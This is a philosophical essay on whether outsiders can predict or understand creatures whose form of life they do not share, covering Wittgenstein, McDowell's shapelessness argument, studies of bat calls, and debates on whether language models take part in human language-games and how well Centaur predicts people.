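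Schilhab, in *Derived embodiment and imaginative capacities in interactional expertise*, gives a reason to think that a way of life can't be learned through language alone. She argues that very young children learn language in ways that tie it to the body, and that adults draw on this when they talk about things they have never done. A woman who has never ridden a horse can understand a friend's story about one that bolted, perhaps because she once lost control of a bicycle on a hill. On this view, Collins could learn from the physicists' talk only because he had already learned to talk as other children do.

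People who have learned a practice through talk alone are hard to find. Rodrigo Ribeiro studied three interpreters who spent more than 30 years helping a Japanese company pass on its steel-making methods to a Brazilian one. They had to become fluent in talk about steel, but they also spent much of their time close to the work, which Ribeiro thinks made learning easier. Collins and Evans reply to his later research that people who are more involved in a practice usually also hear more talk about it, so it is hard to tell which helped them.

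Selinger and Collins are partly talking about different learners. Selinger asks how anyone acquires a first language, while the Imitation Games test adults who have had one for decades. The pretenders shared most ordinary human experiences with the people they imitated, such as growing up and losing arguments, and differed from them mainly in one sense or skill. The games are therefore good evidence that talk can fill a gap in an otherwise shared life, at least well enough for conversation, but they can't show how much a creature that shared none of that life would learn from talk.

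Madeleine comes closest of these cases to such a learner, but even she had grown up with people who fed her and talked to her. Collins and Evans also admit that Sacks's account of her is not a reliable source, because he wrote it for a different purpose.

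## Whether outsiders can predict a creature whose life they do not share

A sociologist who wants to pass as a physicist has to talk like one, but someone who only wants to predict what physicists will do next may need to learn much less. Wittgenstein's angry man and Schroeder's bed salesman both suggest that we can learn to predict people we don't understand. Anyone who has watched the salesman for a few minutes knows that he will put a bag over his head when the next customer says "mattress".

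But this knowledge doesn't help viewers predict much else. If a customer asks for a mattress in French, or writes the word on a slip of paper, viewers can't tell whether the salesman would reach for his bag, because they don't know what he has against the word. Imagine another salesman who winces at "mattress" because he once lost his savings in a mattress business. We understand his reason, so we can guess that he would also wince at the French word, or at a mattress van passing the window, although we have never seen him do either.

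Following someone therefore helps us predict what they will do in new kinds of situations. Outsiders who can't follow a creature need another way to make such predictions, and one well-known argument suggests that they may not have one.

### Concepts with no shape from outside

People who know what tact is can recognise it in very different actions. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, points out that it can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, or to stay and draw attention to oneself. Interrupting a speaker may be impolite, yet tactful if it saves him from a blunder. An outsider who had no idea of tact, and recorded only who moved, spoke and interrupted, would have trouble saying what these actions have in common.

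The philosopher John McDowell made a general argument of this kind in 1981, in a passage that Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes and examines. Applied to tact, it goes roughly like this:

1. Two actions can't differ only in that one is tactful and the other isn't. There must be some other difference between them.
2. It doesn't follow that all tactful actions share a feature that someone could describe without using the idea of tact.
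3. If they share no such feature, an outsider who lacks the idea has nothing to look for in a new case.
4. So the outsider may be unable to go on applying the word as competent speakers do, however many examples she has seen.

Philosophers call a concept *shapeless* if the things it applies to have nothing in common that we could describe without using the concept. "Cruel" and "funny" are good candidates. If "funny" is shapeless, someone who uses a comedian's pauses and voice to predict when the audience will laugh should do badly when the comedian tries a new kind of joke.

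McDowell claimed only that concepts like these *may* be shapeless. Väyrynen finds no positive argument in the literature that they are, and Roberts agrees that nobody has a decisive argument on either side. Väyrynen adds that if value words are shapeless, many words that have nothing to do with values probably are too, possibly including "pain" and "belief". That should make us hesitate to conclude that nobody can predict how people will use a shapeless word. Dentists know quite well which procedures will make their patients complain of pain, whether or not everything painful has some further feature in common.

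### Two rules for one series

Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that McDowell drew on Wittgenstein's discussion of following rules. The series 1, 5, 11, 19 shows how someone could be right about every case so far and wrong about the next. One rule that produces it is *n*² + *n* − 1, where *n* is a number's place in the series. The fifth number would then be 25 + 5 − 1 = 29.

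Adding (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4) to the rule doesn't change the first four numbers, because one of the brackets is zero at each of those places. At the fifth place the product is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24, which raises the result to 53.

| Place in the series | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 1 | 5 | 11 | 19 | 29 | 41 |
| Second rule | 1 | 5 | 11 | 19 | 53 | 161 |

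We can make the fifth term any number by multiplying the added product by a suitable constant. For instance, adding half the product gives 41. Similarly, if a visitor has heard people call forty actions tactful, many different rules would fit all forty.

But the people she is studying also learned the word from a limited number of examples. McDowell attributes their agreement to their shared form of life. He quotes Stanley Cavell on people sharing "routes of interest and feeling, senses of humor and of significance". On this view, a child who grows up among these people finds the same continuations natural, much as most of us find 29 natural and would never think of 53.

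The example doesn't show that outsiders can't predict. Infinitely many curves fit all the past positions of the moon, yet astronomers predict eclipses without sharing a form of life with it. An outsider can also test her guesses. If she writes 53 and the teacher shakes his head, she can cross out the second rule and every other rule that gives 53. Her disadvantage is that she may not know which rules to try first. People who grow up in a community acquire good first guesses without effort, while an outsider may have to work through many bad ones.

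### Whether there has to be a pattern

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply to McDowell that a concept people can learn must have a pattern. For example, nobody can encounter every game, but after enough examples, people can say whether a new activity is a game, and they mostly agree. Jackson and his colleagues think the best explanation is that the examples had something in common and that people picked it up. Tsu (2012) sets out and criticises this reasoning in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*.

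The pattern shared by things we call by the same word may be complicated. Wittgenstein thought that only overlapping similarities unite games, like those among members of a family. Jackson and his colleagues reply that such things still share an either-or pattern. For example, perhaps every game involves competition, make-believe, or a test of skill.

In another example, an outsider could record everything that matters. A woman hears that someone broke a promise and thinks it was wrong. Then she learns that breaking it saved a life and decides it was right. Later she learns that many more people died as a result, and she returns to her first opinion. An outsider who knew only the rule that breaking promises is wrong would be mistaken about the second judgement, but could see which piece of news had changed the woman's mind.

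One objection Tsu collects, among several, is that it is hard to see how people learn the pattern if it is very complicated, and somebody should have been able to state it by now if it is simple. This isn't decisive, because people can learn things they can't state. Most of us recognise a friend's voice on the phone without being able to say how.

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to decide that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is. This suggests that people compare things with typical examples rather than checking for a feature that all birds share. According to John Horty, knowing a concept involves knowing rules of thumb and when they fail. For example, birds fly, but penguins don't.

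Rosch and Horty may be right that concepts don't need a common feature. If so, Jackson and his colleagues are wrong about concepts, but prediction is no harder for outsiders. A visitor can also learn typical examples and rules of thumb, and she can be right about most new cases, though perhaps not all.

Tsu's example of jade also helps the outsider more than he intends. People use the word for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry. Tsu thinks "being jadeite or nephrite" is too trivial to count as something the stones have in common. This description may be no use to a philosopher looking for moral principles, but a customs officer with a testing kit could use it to predict which stones an honest jeweller will call jade.

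A better example for McDowell's side is an elderly man who puts on bright costumes and dances for his aged parents. Tsu says a Chinese observer would see this as filial piety, while a foreigner who had watched it several times might have no idea why. The foreigner could still predict what people would say about the next such dance. He would find it much harder to predict whether they would praise a son who hides a serious illness from his parents. For that, he would need either some idea of what the dance is for or many more examples.

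### Predicting what people will say

McDowell's argument is about identifying exactly which actions really are cruel and which jokes really are funny. Someone predicting an audience needs to know only what it will laugh at, including any bad jokes it laughs at by mistake, and can do well without getting every joke right. The recommender system in the museum experiment was often wrong about which jokes people would like, but it still did better than their friends and relatives.

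Roberts distinguishes two claims philosophers have made about an outsider who tries to copy how insiders use a word like "tactful". The first is that she can't succeed, because there is no pattern for her to find. The second is that she is very unlikely to succeed unless she comes to share their evaluations, because the pattern is too hard to detect any other way. Only the first claim requires shapelessness. The second is enough to explain why a visitor who takes notes at parties makes slow progress, and it allows that a more patient observer might succeed.

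As Tsu interprets McDowell, what unites the things we call cruel may lie in us and not in the things. If so, an outsider could study us instead. Observers like Nagel's Martians, who might understand human brains better than we do, could perhaps predict when we will laugh from what our brains do when we hear a joke, without finding anything that all jokes have in common. This would be extremely laborious, but McDowell's argument doesn't rule it out. At most, the argument shows that an outsider who looks only at the jokes can't match the insiders exactly.

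### Quarrels in a bat colony

Animals provide a practical test, since the people who study them are clearly outsiders. For *Everyday bat vocalizations contain information about emitter, addressee, context, and behavior*, Prat, Taub and Yovel (2016) kept 22 Egyptian fruit bats in two cages and recorded them around the clock for 75 days. The calls these bats make in the roost all sound much the same to a human ear. Almost all of them come during quarrels, as when bats squabble over food, perches and places in the sleeping cluster, or when females protest at males trying to mate with them.

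Trained students watched videos of the quarrels. They noted which bat had called, which bat it was calling to, what the quarrel was about and what happened next. They left out any call if they weren't sure who had made it. After further selection the researchers had 14,863 calls by seven adult females. They trained a program on some of these calls and then used it to sort others.

| What the program had to identify | Correct | Correct by guessing |
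|---|---|---|
| Which of the seven females was calling | 71% | 14% |
| Which of four kinds of quarrel it was | 61% | 25% |
| Which bat the caller was addressing (for the female with the most recordings) | 50% | 33% |
| Whether the two bats would stay together or part | 62% | 50% |

The researchers checked whether the program was only detecting that the caller had food in her mouth. When they limited the food quarrels to those in which the caller's mouth was empty, the program still identified the kind of quarrel 64% of the time. Its accuracy across all quarrels rose from 61% to 75% when it worked out which bat was calling before classifying the quarrel.

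No single feature of the sound distinguished quarrels over food. The different kinds of quarrel overlapped a great deal and differed mostly in a few extreme values in a small part of each call. Prat and colleagues compare this to guessing that a conversation is about food because someone says "banana". The result fits Jackson's view that a pattern can be usable even when nobody can easily put it into words.

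Only the last row of the table is about what the bats would do next, and 62% is not much better than a coin toss. The program did somewhat better, relative to guessing, when it also had to predict which bat would leave, getting 41% right where guessing would get 25%. It had no information about the timing of the sounds, so these figures probably understate what a bat could learn by listening.

The program also depended on people who could tell what the bats were quarrelling about. Sandis lists birth, death, sexual relations, hunger and thirst among the things we share with other animals, and argues that understanding depends on sharing some things like these. The students could recognise a quarrel over food or an unwanted advance because people have these too. The program showed that the calls fit the students' categories fairly well, but a version of McDowell's worry still applies. If the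 bats also distinguish between quarrels in some way that no human would notice, a program trained on the students' labels wouldn't reveal it.

### What the bats notice

A program's success in sorting calls doesn't show that the animals sort them too. A doctor may recognise an illness from a cough, although the patient doesn't mean anything by coughing and his family hears nothing unusual. Prat and colleagues use "information" to mean what a listener could learn from the sound of a call, and they say that its natural function is still unknown. The differences between calls may simply reflect how upset the caller is.

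Researchers can find out what animals notice by playing calls back to them. In *Acoustic Features and Recognition of Distress Calls in Rhinolophus nippon*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with greater horseshoe bats from a cave in north-east China. They held each bat, gently touched its back and recorded its distress calls. A program then used 18 measurements of each syllable, such as length and pitch, to identify the caller, its age group or its sex.

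For the playback test, the researchers put a bat in a cage and repeated one recording until the bat had been still and silent for 30 seconds. Then they switched to another recording. If the bat moved or called, they counted it as having noticed a difference. They tested 20 bats and played a burst of noise at the end to check that each bat was still awake and listening.

| What changed | Program correct | Correct by guessing | Bats that reacted to the change | Bats that reacted to a switch without it |
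|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller | 51.7% | 10% | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Adult or young bat | 82.4% | 50% | 17 and 18 of 20 | 7 and 5 of 20 |
| Sex | 63.9% | 50% | 18 and 18 of 20 | 7 and 4 of 20 |

(Where the table gives two numbers of bats, they are for changes in each direction, or for each age group or sex.)

The paper also gives higher accuracies for the program, of 88%, 89% and 67%, but the researchers tested the lower figures against chance. Even the lower figures may be too high for age and sex, because syllables from the same bats appeared in both the training and the test material. A program that had learned to recognise a particular male could get his sex right without having learned how males sound in general, and it might do worse with bats that were not in the training material.

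The playback results are better evidence of the distinctions the bats themselves make. A bat that ignored a second call from the same caller, but stirred when another bat called, had apparently heard the difference. The results for sex are harder to interpret, because changing the caller's sex always means changing the caller too.

None of this shows what the calls mean to the bats. Someone who knows no Hungarian can hear when a second person starts speaking on Hungarian radio. Likewise, a bat that stirs at a new voice may recognise a relative or a rival, or may just hear something unfamiliar. We would learn more from how free-flying bats respond to distress calls. Hao and colleagues mention a 1976 experiment in which recorded distress calls of little brown bats attracted other bats to the loudspeaker, but those bats might have come to help, to drive off a predator or to find out what the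 danger was.

### Whales, chimpanzees and what a recording leaves out

Sperm whales communicate in *codas*, short patterns of clicks that researchers have usually classified by the number of clicks and the timing between them. *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* describes a further difference in sound quality, similar to the difference between human vowels, and concludes that it "might be a meaningful feature" of how the whales communicate. The caution is appropriate, because finding this difference teaches us something about codas but doesn't let us understand what they mean.

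We probably couldn't learn what such differences mean from recordings alone. *Utterance evolution*, a review of how animals combine signals, treats observing animals in their natural surroundings as the necessary starting point. For example, chimpanzees give a particular bark when they hunt monkeys, and the review points out that this situation doesn't arise in captivity. A researcher who recorded every sound made in a zoo might never hear the bark. If she found it in an archive, she would have no way to guess that it had to do with hunting.

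An observer can learn what a chimpanzee's hunting bark means without joining the hunt, but she has to be there to see when the chimpanzees bark, which others respond and what they do next. Wittgenstein's explorer also starts from what people do when they speak, though the explorer has much more in common with those people than the observer has with chimpanzees.

### Answering the animals

Where Wittgenstein writes of being unable to relate to someone, Schroeder's translation also gives the German verb, *verkehren*, which means to have dealings with someone. A program can sort recordings of bats perfectly without having any dealings with bats.

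Yossi Yovel, one of the researchers in the fruit-bat study, and Oded Rechavi, also of Tel Aviv University, have proposed a test called the Doctor Dolittle challenge, in which a machine must communicate with an animal. According to The Week's *When and how could humans talk to animals?*, to pass, the machine would have to use the animal's own signals in a variety of contexts and get the animal to respond as it would to another of its kind. The test resembles Collins's Imitation Game, with the animal as the judge.

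These conditions exclude some easy successes. A dog that sits on command has learned a human signal. A hunter who attracts ducks with a whistle uses the ducks' own signal, but only in one context, and may not know what else ducks use it for.

In *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (2023), Yovel and Rechavi accept that programs can already generate new animal sounds, but the difficulty is knowing which context each sound belongs to. They think the human *umwelt*, the world as our senses and needs present it, will always bias people's judgement about this. For example, we might label a quarrel between bats as a dispute over a perch when, for the bats, it is mainly about rank.

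Researchers can let a program group bat calls without human labels, but then they have to test its groups in controlled experiments. The program might separate two sets of calls only because one microphone hissed. Playing both sets to bats could expose the mistake, since the bats would presumably respond to them in the same way.

Animals also may not have much to talk about with us. Collins could learn physics over lunch because physicists discuss it there. Even a fluent impostor among the caged fruit bats could do little except quarrel, because that is nearly all they use their calls for in the roost. She would have to learn what else matters to a bat in some other way.

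Ynetnews' *Talking to animals as people fantasize* reports Yovel and Rechavi's conclusion that understanding animal language will take a very long time and may be impossible. The obstacles they describe are better evidence that it will be slow than that it may be impossible. Human bias is a serious problem if people make all the decisions, but in playback experiments the animals' responses can reveal our mistakes. If bats respond differently to two calls we had classed as the same, we know our categories were too coarse.

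Passing the challenge might not mean understanding a bat. Suppose a machine learned exactly which call makes a neighbour move along the perch, and could do the same in a dozen other situations. Its makers might then know how to produce each response without understanding it, just as the bed salesman's colleagues know how to get the bag off his head.

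## Whether language models share the human form of life

A *language model*, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has a vast amount of human writing to work from, while a program that sorts bat calls has only recordings and some students' notes. Engineers start with a program that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. They run it on this writing and adjust it to give higher probabilities to the words people wrote. After "Twinkle twinkle", for example, it should come to favour "little". People then rate the program's answers to questions, and the engineers adjust it to give answers more like the ones the raters prefer. Many newer models also learn from images. Companies connect them to search engines, calendars and other software, so a user can ask a model to find a flight and buy the ticket.

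A language model's training covers a good deal of what Wittgenstein called a form of life. People play many of his language-games in writing, such as telling jokes and thanking, and others reply that the joke was in poor taste or the thanks came late. Human raters correct the model a little as a teacher would. When the model buys a ticket, its words also have consequences outside the conversation.

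Nobody nursed a language model, taught it to share or sent it to bed, and it doesn't get hungry. If it books the wrong flight, the passenger misses her sister's wedding and the airline may have to refund her, but the model loses nothing. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* distinguishes the context of a remark, which includes the world people live in, from its "co-text", which is its relations to other text. Language models compute with co-text. For a woman at a bus stop, the context of "It's late" includes the rain and the empty road, but a model trained only on text has just the sentences that people tend to write before and after those words.

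### Neither a lion nor a Martian

A lion has a body, gets hungry and grew up among other lions, so it shares with us much of what comes before language, although we have to imagine it talking. A chatbot does talk, but it lacks most of those other things. Wittgenstein's explorer can recognise what people are doing before she knows any of their words. A person using a chatbot, by contrast, understands the words at once because they belong to her own language, but she has much less behaviour to compare them with.

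We therefore can't simply apply the usual argument about the lion to chatbots. The argument depends on the premise that a lion's words would get their meaning from the lives of lions, but a chatbot's words got their meaning from human lives.

Nagel's Martians are outsiders because their experiences are of kinds unlike ours, whereas a language model may have no experiences at all, and so no point of view from which to understand ours. On the other hand, its training text includes many first-hand descriptions of toothache, sunsets and embarrassment, which Martians who had studied only our brains would lack. Blind people also learn about colour from such descriptions, but they can connect them with warmth, sound and other things they have experienced.

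Philosophers also disagree about whether a chatbot says anything. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* gives the example of a model that answers a question with "The capital of France is Paris". Someone could believe that the model has made a move in one of our language-games without believing that it has any experience.

### Outsiders who use our words

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, gave an influential early argument that language models do not share the human form of life, at least not in the full sense. He imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says Burundi. Because Bob is often wrong about such things, Alice also asks a simple chatbot, which gives the same answer.

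Bob knows Alice is asking and has some idea why she wants to know. If she doubts him, he can look at a map, ask someone else or argue. The chatbot's answer comes from a model of which words tend to follow which. Shanahan points out that knowing "Burundi" is likely to come next is different from knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, someone may know that "little" follows "Twinkle twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" is not a fact that anyone could know.

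The comparison shows only that predicting words isn't the same as knowing facts. A program could still have developed something like knowledge because that helps it predict words. Shanahan replies that whatever has developed inside the model, the model can't check its words against the world. He concludes that a simple chatbot "cannot participate fully in the human language game of truth".

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explained that he was giving advice about when to use the word "belief", and rejected some readers' interpretation that language models just predict words and so could never have beliefs. He thinks the word was originally used in situations where one person asks another whether a pot is full of water, and the other looks in and reports back. A chatbot that only exchanges text can't do this. A system that takes in pictures or looks things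 up comes closer, and one that can send a robot to look in the pot comes closer still. With each step, Shanahan thinks, we need fewer reservations about using the word "belief".

So, by Shanahan's own account, engineers can weaken the argument by adding abilities. They had already begun by 2024, when Shanahan noted in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* that the main commercial chatbots could handle images and use other software.

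Even a talking robot would still differ from people in its upbringing. Children learn to speak by doing things with other people, while the robot's language model learned from text before it had a body. Shanahan adds that people's expectations of each other rest on a common evolutionary history, so we may expect the wrong things of a robot that talks as we do. This is a good reason to be careful in predicting what the robot will do, but a weaker reason to deny that it takes part in a conversation about the pot.

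### Who answers for a wrong answer

Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes an argument that would be just as strong if models improved. It relies on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who held that asserting something means taking on a commitment. Other people keep track of a speaker's commitments, ask for reasons and hold her to what she said.

Suppose a chatbot on a ferry company's website tells a traveller that the last boat leaves at nine, when it leaves at eight. In Fenoglio's view, only the people involved can treat the answer as a mistake or be responsible for it, and the answer did not count as information until the traveller took it as information. A better model would give the right time more often, but it would not change any of this. Fenoglio cites Wittgenstein's lion and holds that the lack of a shared practical background matters "with even greater force" for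 language models.

Some models can report quite accurately on habits they acquired in training, which one might see as a step towards answering for themselves. Fenoglio replies that answering for what one says is a position among other people, who can challenge and penalise the speaker. On this view, "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion", so no test of a model's abilities could show that it had such a position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

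This seems right about who should apologise to the traveller. But small children take part in language-games long before they can answer for much. A three-year-old who says that the cat is in the garden, when it is asleep upstairs, is still telling her father where the cat is, even though she is wrong. Fenoglio could reply that her father corrects her because she will one day have to answer for what she says. That is probably true, but it means that people let children take part before they can answer for what they say, and people could perhaps do the same for machines.

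Fenoglio also holds that an output no human ever reads has no communicative standing. This is hard to accept now that programs deal with each other. If a travel agency's program cancels a hotel room by sending a message to the hotel's program, the room is free, even if no one at either company reads the message. Fenoglio would say that the message counts only because people set up the booking system and will eventually check it. But a night clerk's cancellation also counts only because of arrangements that other people made. The main difference is that the clerk's manager can blame her. Fenoglio's case therefore rests on accountability, and it doesn't show that a program's only role in a language-game is to supply words for people to interpret.

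### Words that need a life behind them

People can hold the clerk to account partly because she cares about her job and needs the money. Mollema (2024), in *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User*, argues that this kind of difference between a person and a chatbot matters for what we can say about the chatbot.

Mollema grants that language models resemble the language users Wittgenstein describes. People who chat online meet only as text, so a program can easily take the place of one of them. But Mollema thinks it is a mistake to call the program lonely or in love. In this respect it is more like the writing machine imagined by the novelist Italo Calvino, which combines words in ways that readers find meaningful.

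Mollema thinks that current models lack a life to maintain. He borrows the idea of a "mortal computer" from Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston, meaning a machine that would have to keep itself going, roughly as an animal does by finding food and staying warm. Mollema concludes that psychological words would make sense for such an artificial form of life if it also resembled us psychologically and used language as we do.

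If a man at a bus stop says "I'm starving", we expect him to be short-tempered, to look for a sandwich and to cheer up when he finds one. We have no reason to expect any of this from a chatbot that prints the same sentence. Shanahan makes a similar point about robots run by language models, which he calls "back-to-front". Animals had bodies and needs long before any of them had language, but engineers attach a finished model of human language to a body with no biological needs.

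The philosopher Martin Stokhof, whom Mollema quotes, follows Wittgenstein in thinking that we see other people as human because of an attitude we acquire by growing up with them, not because we infer it from evidence. If children grow up with AI in sufficiently similar ways, Stokhof expects them to have the same attitude towards it. Our form of life would then have changed to include the machines, whether or not they had acquired one like ours.

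This may well be correct as a prediction about children. But a girl who grows up with a brother fights with him over the last biscuit, and he minds when she gets it. For growing up with a machine to be similar enough, the machine might also have to want things. Stokhof's condition may therefore require much of what Mollema asks for.

Mollema's requirement is also more convincing for some words than for others. Having a body that needs food matters a great deal to "I'm starving" but very little to "The station is on the left", which a listener can follow without knowing whether the speaker is hungry.

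### Taking part through use and correction

If some language-games require so little, programs may already be playing them. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) defends a view of this kind using artificial agents that began without any language. The agents developed their own signals while learning a task for which the researchers rewarded them. Like Wittgenstein's builder and assistant, they used the signals regularly and as part of a coordinated activity, and a signal could be right or wrong by a public standard. The paper concludes that this meets the criteria for a language-game.

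Others make the case for language models. Beran (2026), in *Alone Together*, reports the philosopher Reto Gubelmann's view that language models did not yet understand language in 2023, but that nothing in principle prevented them from mastering it, because mastery consists in use. *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* (2025) discusses when we might say that such systems understand, and emphasizes the role of dialogue in giving words a social basis. *LLM forms of life*, a blog post, defends a wide sense of "knowing a language" and identifies a form of life with playing many language-games. This identification is too hasty, because speaking is only part of a form of life, which also includes activities such as eating, getting upset and looking after children.

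An example supports the more modest claim that programs take part in some language-games. A woman asks her assistant program to book a table for six, and it books one for four. She types "No, six", the program changes the booking, and six people have dinner. This is much like a builder asking for five slabs and sending his assistant back when he brings four. Even Shanahan allows that when a system sends real emails and makes real purchases for someone, "there is little to distinguish role play from authenticity".

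Wittgenstein's remarks about rules also suggest how to train such programs. Suppose a manager tells a new secretary to clear his Friday. She cancels his meetings but leaves his dentist's appointment, because she has spent her life among people who keep appointments. A program might cancel the appointment too. The manager could add a rule about dentists, but he would soon need others for funerals and school plays. No list of rules covers every case, and people manage without one because they have learned from similar examples and corrections. So engineers should probably train the program on examples of many different people carrying out such requests, and correct its mistakes.

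This method could succeed even with a program that took no part in the practice, because its only goal is to make the program do what people expect. Fenoglio argues more generally that producing what a rule requires isn't the same as following it, because someone who follows a rule can be asked to justify what she did. In the restaurant case, though, the difference is getting hard to find. The program might reply that the woman's first message said four, and she could then check the message and admit her mistake, roughly as she would with a human assistant.

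The difference is easier to see in a conversation Beran describes. He asked ChatGPT for songs with a quality he called "melancholic euphoria" and gave a Stereolab song as an example. ChatGPT's descriptions read like dictionary entries, and suggestions such as Radiohead's "Karma Police" seemed to miss the quality he meant. Later versions did better and named a few songs already on his playlist.

Beran soon gives up when the chatbot suggests a hopeless song. The quality of the suggestions isn't his main complaint, since his friends also suggest hopeless songs. When they do, he laughs at them, they defend themselves or give in, and eventually they may all find a song that fits a description none of them could explain. Beran thinks he responds differently to his friends because friends trust each other and have a whole life in common in which a silly suggestion can be funny. He presents this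 as an observation about people's current attitudes towards chatbots, not about what chatbots lack inside or will be able to do.

Beran's experience is limited evidence, since other people may enjoy teasing a chatbot about its taste in music. But it suggests why understanding someone takes more than producing suitable words, just as Anna can quote the right lines from her husband's favourite comedian and still spoil the joke.

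### How much comes with the words

Collins's work suggests that learning the language of a practice may teach more of the practice than Beran's example implies. If a sociologist can gain interactional expertise in physics without doing any physics, a program that learns from human language might gain a good deal of our form of life without a human body. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts part of this. He repeats his view that in some senses "language contains practice", and he thinks that language models learn in a much more human way than older programs, which followed rules that programmers wrote after questioning experts.

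But Collins denies that learning from the internet is the same as *socialisation*, the process by which people become members of a group. In his account, a child first learns from her family how to speak, what counts as clean or dirty, and the difference between telling the truth and lying. School and work come later. A language model instead learns first from an enormous amount of text, and people try to teach it how to behave only afterwards.

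Collins uses this to explain why early chatbots made things up so fluently. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books. One had the wrong date and a mistake in its title, one didn't seem to exist, and two were altered versions of books by other people. He compares the chatbot to a psychopath but considers it worse off in one way because it doesn't know what truth is.

The false list is weak evidence for Collins's explanation, since engineers might fix the error by making the program check a library catalogue. The order of learning may matter more. Someone who emigrates at forty can learn a new country's manners quite well, but she already knows from childhood what manners are for. Collins doesn't think the gap is permanent. He suggests that systems that become good enough at understanding speech and recognising objects might acquire the equivalent of a child's early socialisation.

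*Large language models and scientific discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) identifies another gap, using the example of gravitational-wave physicists who decided to ignore a paper from the fringes of their field. The physicists relied largely on *tacit knowledge*, which is knowledge that people have but haven't put into words. They had built it up mostly by talking among themselves. Language models learn from what people write down, so they miss much of this talk.

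This is a serious objection to using Collins's earlier work to defend language models. He learned about physics at lunch with physicists, and someone who had read only their published papers would have learned much less. Engineers could train a model on recordings of the lunches, so the gap may be only a practical one. But people say different things in front of someone they trust, and physicists who knew that a company was recording them might keep their opinion of a colleague's paper to themselves.

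Collins and Thorne also conclude that the intelligence lies in the humans and not in the models. ChatGPT failed a puzzle in 2023, and models solved it about a year later. They attribute the later success mainly to what people had written about the puzzle in the meantime. That could explain how a model answers a question people have already discussed, but it would not explain a correct answer to a problem nobody had solved.

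*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes an argument by Budding that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the sense used by the philosopher Martin Davies, which concerns how a system is organised internally. Collins uses the term for knowledge that belongs to a group and that newcomers acquire by joining it. A model could have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense without having it in Collins's.

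In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) question an assumption behind many claims about language models, that a language is a distinct and complete thing which a model could capture. If speaking is something people do together and keep changing as they do it, then no collection of text contains all of it, and models can't have absorbed the whole of our form of life from text. They may still have absorbed much of it, since a person who has read a thousand letters between strangers usually knows a lot about how those people lived.

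### Understanding the machines

People may also have trouble understanding these systems. Shanahan thinks we come to regard a strange creature as conscious by spending time with it in a world we share. A diver can follow an octopus, touch it and put new objects within its reach, but nobody can do this with a chatbot that only exchanges text. We could meet a robot run by a language model, and then it would at least make sense to argue about whether it was conscious. If something's behaviour remained completely unintelligible, Shanahan thinks words like "conscious" wouldn't apply to it, and he rejects Nagel's idea that it might have experiences we could never know about. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) places text-only chatbots close to this limit. Their language is very like ours, but in other ways they are stranger than a bee or an octopus, which have bodies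 and share some of our biological history. He suggests that we may have to speak of their consciousness poetically, without aiming at literal truth. Nagel's Martians are a good reply to his general claim about unintelligible behaviour, because they could be just as baffled by us and would be wrong to conclude that we weren't conscious.

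## How well AI systems predict people and describe human experience

Researchers can test how well a language model predicts people without deciding whether it shares any of our form of life. They can also ask it about colours, tastes and pain, and compare its answers with human ones. Most of this work is about prediction, and the best-known system built to predict people is Centaur.

### Ten million choices

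*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model built from Llama, an openly available language model. The researchers collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. In one experiment, people chose repeatedly between two slot machines, and the text lists each choice and the points it won or lost. The researchers then trained Llama further to predict the choices.

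Researchers tested Centaur on people whose sessions they had kept out of its training. The score depends on the probability the model assigned in advance to each choice a person made. A score of 0.44, for instance, corresponds to a typical probability of *e*^−0.44, or about 64%. The table converts the published scores this way.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' model for the task |
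|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines, a number missing from the training | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems, a subject missing from the training | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur has no body and has never wanted to win anything, yet it predicts strangers' behavior better than models that psychologists designed for the purpose. This is further evidence that prediction doesn't require a shared life. But Centaur learned from an enormous record of other people's behavior, in addition to the human writing Llama had learned from, so its success doesn't show how well an outsider could predict people without such a record.

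Centaur also seems to have acquired some of our difficulty in predicting agents unlike us. In one experiment, participants had to guess the moves of either another person or an artificial player in simple economic games. When Centaur took a participant's place, it guessed 64% of the human moves correctly but only 35% of the artificial ones. The human participants had also found people easier to predict than artificial players.

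### Whether Centaur uses the task

Suppose a woman usually changes slot machines after two losses in a row. A program could learn this habit from the sequence of her choices without using anything it had read about slot machines. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in people's earlier choices.

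Liu and Ding make a similar criticism in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). They replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to output the letter J every time. Centaur didn't follow the order. Its predictions were worse than before but still better than those of the psychologists' models. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't understand instructions. But the rest of the text still showed participants pressing other keys, so a person asked to predict their next choice would also have concluded that they weren't following the order.

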